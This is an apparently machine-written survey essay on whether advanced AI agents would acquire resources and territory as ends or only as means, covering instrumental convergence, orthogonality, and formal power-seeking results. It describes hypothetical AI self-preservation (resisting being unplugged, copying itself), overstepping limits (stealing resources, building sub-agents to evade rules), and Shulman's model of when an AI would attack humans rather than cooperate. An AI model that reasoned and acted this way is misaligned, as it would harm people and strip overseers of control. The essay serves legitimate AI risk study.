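# Would Advanced AI Agents Seek Resources and Territory for Their Own Sake or Only as a Means?

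## What the question asks and where it came from

Resource acquisition is one of the older topics in the study of AI risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) roughly defines an AI agent as a system that has goals in the outside world, holds beliefs about that world, and does whatever it believes will best achieve its goals. Many arguments about such agents assume that a sufficiently capable one would keep acquiring matter, energy and computing power far beyond what its task seems to require, first on Earth and then perhaps across space. It might value these resources for their own sake, or it might gather them only because they help with something else, such as proving theorems or curing diseases. The two cases can look alike from the outside for a long time, but they lead to different expectations about when the agent would stop.

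### Means, ends and expansion

An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps to achieve a final goal. Some writers use "terminal" or "intrinsic" instead of "final". "Intrinsic" comes from an older philosophical discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* characterises intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake".

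Money can be an instrumental goal or a final one. Someone saving for a house pursues money instrumentally, and saves much less once they own the house. A miser pursues money as a final goal, and keeps saving whatever they buy. Money is also a *convergent instrumental goal*, meaning an instrumental goal that is useful for a wide range of final goals, such as owning a house or endowing a hospital.

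*Expansion* here means acquiring more matter, energy, computing power or territory, on Earth or in space. It includes a program renting more servers and a fleet of probes settling other solar systems.

How much reason an agent has to expand depends heavily on its final goals. A *local goal* concerns only one bounded region, such as the home planet. A *location-neutral goal* counts an outcome equally wherever it occurs. One deliberately unrealistic example in *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page of the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, is the goal of filling the universe with as much diamond as possible. A diamond in another galaxy adds as much to that goal as a diamond on Earth. An agent with a local goal may still send machines far away if something useful comes back. If nothing useful can come back, distant resources are worth nothing to it, but an agent with the diamond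 goal can still use them where they are.

A *satiable goal* is one that a limited amount of resources can satisfy fully or almost fully. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Calculating as many digits of pi as possible is not satiable, since there is always another digit. Whether a goal is satiable doesn't depend on whether it is tied to a place. The 32 paperclips may count equally wherever they are, and an agent that wants its home planet to be as safe as possible has a local goal that it may never finish pursuing.

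The last term is *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses the word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic could qualify, and so could a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, one that reasons far better than any human. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach. Bostrom also warns against assuming that a singleton would tend to enlarge its own powers as large human bureaucracies do. An agent without rivals lacks one common reason to expand, the fear that somebody else will take the resources first. If it still expands, the reason must be its final goals or worry about rivals it has not yet met.

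### Why the distinction matters for prediction

An agent that expands as a means stops when further expansion no longer serves its end. An agent that values expansion itself stops only when it can go no further or when its other goals outweigh the gain. A little notation helps to show when these rules give different results. Suppose an agent holds $R$ units of resources. Let $G(R)$ be how well it can achieve its other final goals with them, and let $c$ be what one more unit costs it, measured on the same scale: energy and time spent, risks run, other aims neglected. If resources are only a means, the agent takes the next unit as long as

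$$G(R+1) - G(R) > c.$$

If the agent also values each unit for its own sake, by an amount $w$, the condition becomes

$$G(R+1) - G(R) + w > c.$$

For a satiable goal, the difference $G(R+1) - G(R)$ shrinks towards zero as $R$ grows, but on the simplest assumption $w$ does not shrink. The first agent therefore stops once extra resources have almost no use left, while the second continues for as long as $w$ is larger than $c$.

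Two situations blur this contrast. The first is a final goal that can never be fully satisfied. The difference $G(R+1) - G(R)$ then stays large, and an agent that wants only diamonds will take all the matter it can reach, even though it has no interest in owning matter as such. The second is when the agent gives up almost nothing by acquiring more. Bostrom argues that a superintelligent singleton would reach this point, so even one built to make 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources to keep rechecking its count. His argument requires that the agent have nothing better to do and lose nothing relevant by continuing, which is a strong condition, but it shows that valuing resources only as a means does not guarantee modest behaviour. The distinction between means and end is most predictive when the final goal is local or satiable and the agent would have to give up something significant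 to expand.

The two cases also differ in how an agent treats what it already has. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that instrumental goals in a well-functioning mind last only as long as they are useful. It gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot doesn't need to fear death to step out of the way of a truck, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is crushed. But if sacrificing itself were the best way to get the coffee delivered, it might do so more readily than a human would. By the same reasoning, an agent that holds territory or energy purely as a means should be willing to burn, trade or abandon it whenever that serves its end better. An agent that values the holding itself would count each of these as a loss.

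### The orthogonality thesis

According to the *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom formulated in the 2012 paper, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Knowing that an agent is extremely intelligent therefore reveals very little about what it ultimately values, or about which kind of agent to expect.

This leaves both answers to the question open. A very intelligent agent could have expansion as a final goal. It could instead have the goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach, or of keeping wilderness untouched, which would give it a reason *against* expanding. Nobody can infer from an advanced agent's intelligence whether it would want territory for its own sake. Bostrom says people cannot simply assume that a superintelligence would share the "renunciation of material acquisitiveness" that humans associate with wisdom. He adds that the thesis concerns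 what is logically possible. How easily a developer could give a machine a particular goal is a separate engineering problem.

The thesis depends on defining "intelligence" narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Bostrom illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but notes that the man could still plan superbly. The thesis can likewise hold even if there are objective moral truths that would motivate any fully rational being, because an agent might plan very well and still lack the faculty for grasping them. Bostrom allows some exceptions. An intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, and a very simple mind may be unable to hold a complex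 goal.

Bostrom uses the phrase "more or less any" for both goals and levels of intelligence, and there is some dispute about how much the phrase concedes. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes two versions of the thesis. The strong version holds that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any given environment, and the weak version holds that nearly every pairing is possible in some environment or other. The paper's counterexamples depend on the agent's environment and count only against the strong version. The weak version is enough to keep both answers possible, but it doesn't show how likely either is in the environments that AI agents will actually inhabit.

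Other critics reject the separation of intelligence from values more thoroughly. Müller and Cannon argue that a generally intelligent machine would also reflect on its final goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a machine needs only skill at achieving goals to pursue a bizarre goal effectively. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence comes with values built in. The paper calls scenarios in which an AI turns the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic. Its account of intelligence is fair for animals, but it is much less clear whether it applies to machines that acquire their abilities in other ways. Even if it does, that might not be reassuring about resources,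 because values that come from a struggle to survive could well include a liking for food, space and safety for their own sake.

### From "drives" to convergent instrumental values

The idea that resources would be useful to almost any capable AI took its present form in the work of the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) attributed four "natural drives" to systems that improve themselves, including efficiency and self-preservation. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which followed a few months later and is better known, defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" and argued that they would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design.

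His standard illustration is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. In the talk that accompanied the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he predicts that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. Nobody has to program in these behaviors, because the robot can't win games if it is unplugged, and space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) extends the reasoning beyond Earth. Most resources are in space, so systems would have a motive to explore it and to get there first.

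In a 2012 paper, Bostrom restated the idea and called it *instrumental convergence*. He argued that certain things would raise an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resource acquisition. Häggström has called the combination of this claim and the orthogonality thesis the "Omohundro-Bostrom theory" of AI goals.

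Bostrom kept the underlying idea but objected to the word "drive". He wrote in a note that the word is short and evocative, but that it suggests these goals act on an AI as psychological drives act on a person, through a felt tug that willpower may occasionally resist. He gave the example of filing a tax return, which is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies because failing to file causes trouble that interferes with nearly everything else they want. People would not normally say they have a drive to file taxes.

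The objection is fair about the connotation of "drives", and Omohundro's own wording contributes to the problem. His 2013 text explains that drives are "instrumental subgoals", which is exactly Bostrom's view, but then likens them to human or animal drives. Readers who take that comparison literally will expect the wrong behaviour. A hungry animal may keep eating after it has had enough, whereas someone who files a tax return only because they have to will stop after filing it correctly. Omohundro and Bostrom agree that agents would expand because expansion is useful. Neither argument requires an agent that enjoys growing or wants territory for its own sake, though neither rules one out.

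### Whether resources help, whether an agent pursues them, and how far it goes

Bostrom's formulation moves in a single sentence from what would be useful to agents to how they would behave, and a good deal of later confusion comes from that step. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits the formulation into separate claims. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would increase the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" adds that they would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

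Thorstad again uses the example of money, which would help him with many of his goals. He would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue some money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and very few seek control over all of humanity. Thorstad thinks most people who don't seek such control find the prospect unappealing, and don't merely expect to fail. Agents have many goals at once, so an agent may not pursue something useful if getting it would conflict with its other goals.

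The corresponding questions about expansion are whether more resources would help the agent, whether it would pursue them, and how far it would go. The first question is irrelevant if expansion is one of the agent's final goals, because the agent would pursue resources whether or not they helped with anything else. It might still stop early if it had other final goals that weighed more. If the agent treats expansion as a means, all three questions need an answer, and showing that resources are useful does not settle how far it would go. Thorstad's threshold, the disempowerment of humanity, is only one degree of expansion, and an agent could cross it without leaving Earth.

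Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish the catastrophic claim, which is weaker than concluding that the claim is false. Tarsney defends part of what Thorstad doubts. He finds some truth in the view that power, which includes resources, is a convergent instrumental goal for idealised agents that always choose the option with the highest expected value. But an observer who does not know an agent's final goals often cannot rank its options by how much power they offer. One option may give the agent more energy and another better information, and which gives it more power can depend on its goals. The observer then cannot use convergence to predict which option the agent will choose. Tarsney expects such predictions to be more useful for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, a condition close to that of Bostrom's singleton.

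## Arguments that expansion is useful for almost any goal

Omohundro and Bostrom both start from the modest observation that most goals take some matter and energy to achieve, and end with machines settling space. Some of the steps in between are much better supported than others.

### From a chess robot to self-replicating probes

In his 2008 talk, Omohundro first argues that a system able to examine and rewrite itself will come to behave like the rational agent of economics. Such an agent assigns every outcome a number, called its *utility*, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. He reasons that other ways of choosing waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up better off by their own standards.

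The 2013 text then returns to the chess robot, which needs computing power to run its search and could use money for chess books and tutors. It benefits from getting these resources early because it can use them for longer and keep others from using them first. Looking for new sources eventually leads it into space. If someone else already holds a resource, the robot will trade for it or steal it, whichever works better, because nothing in its utility function counts against theft.

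Omohundro also describes self-protection as a motive for spreading out. Damage is usually confined to one place, so a system that keeps copies of itself in distant places is harder to destroy. This motive applies even to an agent that already has all the energy and computing power it can use.

However, an agent can also benefit from using the resources it already has more efficiently. A better search algorithm takes the robot a one-time effort and helps it for the rest of its existence. Omohundro expects a rational system to divide its resources so that the last unit spent on each part of its work yields the same gain. If the same rule governs expansion, an agent with inefficient software might put off expanding for quite a while, because improving the software would yield more. Acquisition becomes attractive as the easy improvements run out.

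Bostrom thinks we have no good grounds to expect that a singleton, an agent with no rivals, would stop at modest resources, such as enough hardware to run its mind and a virtual world to live in. It would lack the social motives, such as status, mates and influence, that he thinks largely explain why people collect far more than they need. But one of his two reasons for doubting that it would stop there is that mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster thought, new lives, backup systems and defences. Such projects could easily consume more than one planet.

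The other reason is that expansion would take few resources from the builder. A *von Neumann probe* is a spacecraft that repairs itself and builds copies of itself from the material it finds, so its builder has to supply only one successful probe. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if each new star system added very little. Bostrom predicts a sphere of infrastructure that grows at some fraction of the speed of light until the accelerating expansion of the universe puts everything else out of reach.

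Bostrom attaches conditions to this. Expansion may not be worth the investment for agents that can't make probes with few resources, or for agents with rivals of similar power. Agents that start late may find nothing left to take. In a note, Bostrom also lists reasons why even a singleton might decline to develop some technology. It may foresee no use for the technology, or judge that developing it would take too many resources. It may have a final value or an earlier commitment that forbids it. It may also doubt its own stability and prefer not to create something that could make a later breakdown worse. He counts space colonisation among the technologies that a singleton would probably perfect, so the list applies to probes too. The worry about stability seems especially relevant to machines that copy themselves without supervision.

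### An agent that cares only about its home

Bostrom thinks even an agent whose goal concerns only one small region would harvest distant stars. It could build computers there to work out better ways of using the matter in its own region, and build ever stronger defences around that region. The returns would decline steeply, but he expects acquiring resources to keep getting easier, so the process might continue indefinitely.

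An agent that cares only about its home region values matter elsewhere only as a resource, so it loses nothing it values when it dismantles a distant planet. An agent that cared about wilderness everywhere would count that as a loss. For the local agent, the only drawbacks are those that affect its home: the material for the first probe, the effort of planning, and any new dangers.

Falling costs are not enough for indefinite expansion, however. Suppose the benefit $b_n$ of the $n$-th extra unit of resources halves each time, while its cost $c_n$ falls more slowly:

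$$b_n = \frac{1}{2^n}, \qquad c_n = \frac{1}{1000\,n}.$$

This agent stops after thirteen units because the fourteenth would take more effort to acquire than it is worth, even though each unit takes less effort than the one before. It would continue forever only if the effort per unit stayed below the shrinking benefit. Self-copying probes could make that possible, because after the launch the agent does nothing more to reach the next star system and would have to make an effort to stop the expansion. The agent then only has to decide whether to launch, weighing everything the probes will ever do for its home against the effort and risks of the launch.

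Self-copying probes pose a serious risk to an agent so protective of one place, because faulty or hostile copies could come back. The benefits of expansion also shrink with distance. Computers have to send their results home and defences have to be close enough to protect it, and cosmic horizons eventually make both impossible. Bostrom's reasoning is persuasive for the home solar system and perhaps for neighbouring stars. It is weaker further out, where each additional system contributes less but the probes can still produce faulty or hostile copies.

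A local goal can also be open-ended in time. The Arbital entry *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a superintelligence that only wants to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. Although the goal concerns one small object, no finite amount of fuel or fortification would complete it. The agent would have far less to do if it wanted the button pressed for only a few days.

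### Thirty-two paperclips

The other hard case is Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and keeps acquiring resources to recheck its count. It does this because it maximises expected utility and can never be certain that it has succeeded. It may have miscounted, or one clip may not meet the specification.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on cost. Let success be worth 1 and failure 0, and suppose that after the first count there is a 1% chance that something is wrong. Suppose also that each further test finds and repairs nine-tenths of whatever errors remain. The first test then adds 0.009 to the agent's expected utility, the second adds 0.0009, and the $n$-th adds

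$$0.9 \times 10^{-(n+1)}.$$

This never reaches zero. If the agent loses nothing by testing, it keeps testing forever. If it loses one billionth of the value of success with each test, it stops after seven tests. Making that loss a thousand times smaller adds only three more.

Seven inspections with the same faulty camera would repeat the same mistake, so the real gains from repeated tests would probably shrink faster than these numbers show. However, the agent could turn to doubts that counting can't remove, such as whether it lives in a computer simulation, which Bostrom mentions in another note. Such doubts might keep it busy for much longer.

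The arguments about the local agent and the paperclip agent both depend on the assumption that further acquisition does less harm to the agent's own goals than the tiny benefit it still brings. Ruined ecosystems and angry neighbours don't matter to an agent that cares only about having 32 paperclips, unless the neighbours might take the paperclips. The assumption fails if expansion puts the main goal at risk, or if the agent has a second goal that expansion sets back even slightly. The arguments also don't apply to an agent that doesn't maximise and stops once it is, say, 99.9% sure it has met its goal.

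When the premise fails, both agents stop expanding, and the paperclip agent stops very early. But once an agent's main goal is almost fully achieved, so little is still at stake that a trivial preference can decide whether it expands. The paperclip agent would stay where it is if it slightly preferred to leave things as they are, but a slight preference for something open-ended would lead it to expand.

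### Many preferences, some of them open-ended

*Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a superintelligence that cares about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things", rather than using the convenient simplification of an agent with only one final goal. It suggests that such an AI might want to become larger or smarter as a final preference. An AI resembling today's language models could plausibly have many preferences about its own internal states, and maximising those might require bigger computers.

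However, they expect even an AI without any such preference to improve itself and gather resources, because both would help with everything else it wants. If they are right, an AI could seek computing power both for its own sake and as a means, and nobody could tell from its growth alone how much each motive contributed.

The authors also expect a superintelligence to prefer a universe it doesn't have to share, since that leaves more resources for any preferences that are not fundamentally satiable. They do not calculate how likely an AI is to have at least one preference like that, but a simple model gives an idea. Suppose each of $n$ preferences has an independent probability $p$ of being open-ended. The chance that at least one of them is open-ended is

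$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is one in ten thousand, this probability is about 1% for a hundred preferences, 63% for ten thousand, and almost 100% for ten million.

The open-ended preference can be a minor one. As the agent's resources grow, it meets its satiable preferences one after another, and any surplus goes to the open-ended one. Someone who cares a great deal about family and food and very slightly about stamps could end up with an enormous stamp collection if they could easily acquire unlimited wealth.

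The weakest assumption here is that a system's preferences are independent of one another. A single training process produces all of them. If that process tends to produce preferences with diminishing returns, all of the system's preferences will probably have them, and the true probability could be much lower than the formula gives.

"Never satisfied" is also ambiguous. An agent whose utility is $1 - 1/R$, where $R$ is the amount of resources it holds, always gains from having more. But going from a million units to a billion adds less than one millionth to its utility, so it behaves much like the paperclip agent and stops expanding as soon as there is a real downside. An agent will expand despite real downsides only if its gains don't diminish, as with the preference for diamonds.

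The same counting argument applies to preferences *against* expansion. Among ten million strange preferences, there may well be some for leaving places untouched. Many of these would have little effect, because an agent that wants to spare the oceans can expand elsewhere. But an objection that grows with every additional star system could cancel a benefit that grows in the same way, depending on which is stronger. Having many preferences makes an agent more likely to have some use for a surplus, but it doesn't show that this use would outweigh the agent's objections.

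Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for the condition that would make such a preference catastrophic, in which an agent values some achievable level of a goal so highly that this outweighs the badness of disempowering humanity. He accepts that future systems will be misaligned to some degree, but thinks that nobody has given good reason to expect misalignment this severe. Part of his case is that language models understand competing aims. Using a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

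Thorstad's test provides some evidence about what the model understands, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do with real resources and a long time to use them. An agent can understand what somebody intended without wanting it, just as people who learn that sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction do not give up contraception. The test also concerns harm to people, and an AI that would never hurt anyone might still see nothing wrong with settling empty star systems.

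### Goals that rule expansion out

The orthogonality thesis complicates predictions of expansion because it also allows goals that discourage expansion. An agent might want to keep wilderness untouched, stay inside the solar system, or use as few resources as possible. Developers might choose such goals because an AI that conserves resources and cares only about local outcomes sounds safer than one without limits. Nobody knows how common these goals would be compared with open-ended ones.

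*Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review, mentions doing nothing as a goal that resources do little to help. People who believe in instrumental convergence can accept this exception, because their claim covers a wide range of goals but not all of them.

But goals that sound limiting often restrict expansion less than they seem to. An agent that cares only about what happens in the solar system may still send probes outside it, for the reasons Bostrom gives. If an agent wants other worlds to stay untouched but expects somebody else to settle them, it has a reason to get there first and guard them.

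A rule about the agent's own conduct, such as taking nothing from beyond a certain boundary, works better, but it would also have to cover whatever the agent builds. In his talk, Omohundro imagines designers who give a system a revulsion against changing its own code, and he suggests it might respond by building other agents to do the modified computations for it. Similarly, a system forbidden to travel could build others that travel, unless the rule covered them too.

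Bales and colleagues also discuss an objection by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that seems to me more damaging than any list of exceptions.

 

Safety depends on which goals future systems actually have, and developers' intentions, training data and technical limits will all shape those goals. A claim about most possible goals could therefore be true and still have little bearing on the systems people build. Even if it were false, somebody could deliberately give an AI the goal of seeking power, and that goal would explain its behaviour without instrumental convergence.

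*AGI safety from first principles* narrows the prediction in a similar way. It predicts that useful instrumental goals will lead to dangerous influence-seeking only in agents whose final goals are large-scale enough to benefit, and which pursue the instrumental goals even when this leads to extreme outcomes. A goal would have to be very large in scale to benefit from settling other star systems, and an AI that books flights, for example, would gain very little from doing so.

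### What counts as promoting a goal

A more technical objection concerns what it means for resources to help. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom needs the claim that acquiring *extreme* levels of resources promotes almost any goal. The natural reading is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but then one has to say more likely than what. "Than doing nothing" fails, because doing nothing is sometimes the best way to succeed. A job candidate might be certain of an offer as long as they don't pester the department. After rejecting other baselines, Sharadin settles on an explicit comparison. Doing $x$ *rather than* $y$ promotes a goal $G$ if

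$$\Pr(G \mid x) > \Pr(G \mid y).$$

Whether extreme acquisition promotes a goal then depends on the alternative. It promotes nearly every goal better than acquiring nothing does, but this makes an agent dangerous only if those are its only two options. Sharadin compares such an agent to a man called Brett, who has a reason to cook and eat people rather than poison. People need to avoid Brett only if he has nothing else to eat. People could likewise make sure that AI agents rarely have to choose between extreme acquisition and acquiring nothing, for example by guaranteeing them a basic income.

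Acquiring extreme amounts of resources would be dangerous in many more situations than acquiring moderate amounts, but Sharadin denies that it promotes almost every goal. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and having a million makes it harder to achieve the goal of being middle-class.

The gum example depends heavily on the words "right now". Without a deadline, a maximiser could use extra resources to make slightly more certain that it had bought gum, just as the paperclip agent rechecks its count. Extreme resources would then raise the probability of success, though by a minute amount. Sharadin says in a note that reasons of this kind are probably extremely weak, and Bostrom says that the benefits of repeated tests diminish steeply. So for easy goals without a deadline, the two disagree less about the size of the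 benefit than about whether anything would outweigh it.

Sharadin's reply about open-ended goals, such as calculating digits of pi, is stronger. Having extreme resources may help with such a goal, but *pursuing* them may not, because the pursuit is harder than a modest effort and can fail in ways that leave the agent much worse off. Many people would like to have millions but would rather not spend their lives chasing them. This is a good reason to expect restraint from agents whose attempts could fail. It applies much less to a singleton with working probes, which can pursue resources with little effort and no resistance.

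Sharadin also tries an account of promotion based on *fit*, on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. If an agent's goal is to count every grain of sand, counting one more grain brings the world closer to that goal, but owning more energy does not. On this account, extreme acquisition promotes only goals that themselves involve extreme resources. Taken alone, the account has trouble with ordinary means, because having a dollar helps someone buy gum but does not resemble having bought it. Sharadin notes that defenders of the account usually combine it with probability, which brings back the earlier comparison.

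To defend his general conclusion, Bostrom would have to show that most superintelligent agents would have open-ended goals, and Sharadin sees no reason to believe that. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares find the informal arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical". They and others have tried to replace these arguments with theorems.

### Agents that are cheap to satisfy

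How much an agent wants also affects whether it would fight for resources that other people hold. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AIs that could plausibly, but not confidently, threaten humanity. He argues that the key factor is how the AI's expected utility from cooperation compares with what it would get from successful aggression and from failure. If $p$ is the chance that aggression succeeds, the AI prefers it when

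$$p\,U_{\text{win}} + (1-p)\,U_{\text{lose}} > U_{\text{coop}}.$$

Set the utility of winning everything at 1 and the utility of losing at 0. The AI then attacks only if $p$ is greater than $U_{\text{coop}}$. Suppose people offer it a secure 1% of all available resources in return for cooperation. The threshold depends on how the AI values resources:

| How utility depends on resources | Value of a secure 1% | Chance of success needed to prefer attack |
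|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | 0.01 | above 1% |
| As the square root of the amount | 0.1 | above 10% |
| Almost satisfied by the 1% share | 0.99 | above 99% |

The figures are only illustrative, but they show why an AI could prefer a deal without sharing human values. The agent in the second row is *risk-averse* about resources, meaning it prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average. Shulman suggests that if robustly safe AIs prove infeasible, developers could still reduce the danger by building systems whose demands are easy to satisfy. People could also make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets from cooperating and what it would get from a successful attack.

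This example assumes that the offer is secure. An AI that expects people to break the agreement or switch it off will value the offer less. *Instrumental Convergence* argues that people who have built one superintelligence may build another that could compete with or destroy the first. If that danger lowers the value of cooperation from 0.99 to 0.6, even the easily satisfied AI prefers to attack when its chance of success is above 60%. The authors expect the same motive in a coalition of AIs that has already agreed to divide the reachable resources, since its members would not want to divide them again with newcomers.

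Risk aversion makes an AI reluctant to risk a fight, but it also makes protection against loss more valuable. Omohundro would advise a system that fears loss to keep copies of itself in many places. For safety, an AI might both accept a modest share of the Earth and want outposts elsewhere.

Shulman's comparison is also weaker when the AI faces no opponent. Taking an unclaimed star system carries no risk of defeat by a rival, so that risk wouldn't deter an AI with modest goals. The AI would still have to weigh a small benefit against the resources and risk involved in launching a probe, as in the case of the 32 paperclips. Having goals that are easy to satisfy could make a vulnerable AI on Earth much less likely to start a conflict, but a secure AI that could launch probes with little effort would need some other reason not to expand.

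## What the mathematical results on power and resources show

To prove a theorem about instrumental convergence, researchers have to state exactly what an agent wants, what it can do and what counts as a resource. This makes it easier to see which assumptions the conclusion depends on. Much of the mathematics is simple, and little of it concerns resources directly. People rarely dispute the mathematics, but they disagree about what it implies for real agents.

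### Regions that share one pool

The main exception is the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who divide the universe into regions. At each time step every region is in some state, and the agent chooses an action for each region. The actions open to it depend on the resources it sends there, which can be energy, matter or even a technology. An action may use up resources, preserve them or produce new ones. Whatever comes out of the regions goes into a single pool, together with anything the agent left idle, and the agent divides up that pool again at the next step. Its utility is a sum over regions,

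$$U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the state in which region $i$ ends up.

The agent is *indifferent* to a region if $U_i$ is the same for every state the region could be in. Anything it does there is then purely a means to something elsewhere. A region offers a *cheap lunch* if the agent can do something there that yields more resources than it uses. Solar panels are the standard example, since they eventually produce more energy than it takes to make them.

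Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region that offers a cheap lunch, and that its best plan leaves enough resources idle to start on it. Then at least one optimal plan takes the lunch. This is a weak result, because a plan that leaves the region alone may be just as good. The stronger theorem adds that the resources must be useful. Let $u$ be the best the agent can do elsewhere without anything from the region, and $U_{\text{with}}$ what it can do elsewhere with the region's resources. If $U_{\text{with}} > u$, every optimal plan takes resources from the region. The result also extends to an agent that cares about the region to some degree. If the region's state can change the agent's utility by at most $\Delta$, every optimal plan still takes resources from it when

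$$U_{\text{with}} > u + \Delta.$$

"Takes resources" only means that the agent performs at least one productive action there. To show an agent stripping a region completely, Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy example, the Bit Universe. Each region is a string of bits, and the agent wants as many bits as possible to be 1, with more weight on some regions than on others. It can burn a bit, which destroys it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 in any region. If the agent gives one region no weight, and the other regions contain at least as many 0s as that region has bits, every optimal strategy burns all of that region's bits or all but one. Leaving two bits unburned would waste energy that the agent could use to improve another region.

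The result depends heavily on the condition about 0s elsewhere. If the ignored region has 100 bits and only ten 0s remain in the other regions, the agent needs to burn just ten bits. Its goal has then become satiable, in the terms of this debate, and it has no reason either to burn or to spare the other ninety.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems are not difficult and will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems are mainly useful as a checklist of conditions, and anyone who expects a powerful AI to leave the Earth alone has to say which one fails. The physicist Frank Tipler, for example, has argued that resources are so abundant that such an AI would have no need to compete with people. But the agent could take the other resources and the Earth's as well, so Tipler would have to show that stripping the Earth would use more resources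 than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find that implausible. Each square metre of land receives around $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day and holds around $10^8$ joules of chemical energy in biomass. Their agent also trades with people only as long as trading brings in more resources than taking. A better defence of Tipler's conclusion would be that the agent's goal can be fully met and that it already has all the energy it can use.

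The model contains no distances, which is its most important simplification for expansion across space. Resources from any region enter the pool at the next time step, and the agent can then use them anywhere. Energy from another galaxy would be available at home as quickly as energy from the Moon. Delay also carries no penalty, since only the final state counts. The model can represent space travel only by keeping some regions out of the agent's reach until it has obtained and spent the right resources.

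According to the stronger theorem, an agent that cares only about its home region will take resources from every other region for as long as those resources make a difference at home. This is a mathematical version of Bostrom's argument that a local agent would harvest distant stars. Like his argument, it holds only for regions whose resources can get home in time to be useful, and the model assumes that this is true of every region.

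### Counting goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) take a different approach, using a model that doesn't need to include resources. They use *Markov decision processes*, a standard model in machine learning. An agent moves between a finite number of states, its actions influence where it goes next, and a *reward function* gives each state a number. A reward that arrives one step later counts $\gamma$ times as much, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so an agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 is very patient. They ask which actions would be best for most reward functions.

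Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the counting with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man turns left, a ghost kills him. If he turns right, he can go on to eat either a cherry or an apple. Take any goal that gives these three outcomes different values, say 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign the values. Death gets the 10 in two of them, and a piece of fruit gets it in the other four. An observer who considers all six equally likely should therefore expect Pac-Man to turn right with probability

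$$\frac{4}{6} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

By the same reasoning, when one action leads to a single outcome and the other to a choice of $n$, the second is better for $n/(n+1)$ of randomly drawn goals. With nine pieces of fruit, turning right is better for 90% of them.

These shares depend on the extra choice being free. Suppose that the three values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that turning right costs $c$ on the same scale. With two pieces of fruit, the share of goals that favour turning right becomes

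$$\frac{2}{3} - c + \frac{c^3}{3}.$$

The share of goals that favour having more options falls below one half once the cost $c$ is greater than about 0.17. With nine pieces of fruit, the majority lasts until the cost reaches about 0.4, and at a cost of 0.5 there is no majority, however many options are added. So even if most goals favour having more options when they are free, most may not favour them when there is a cost.

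Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They work out how well the agent could do from a given state $s$ under each reward function $R$, and then take the average:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

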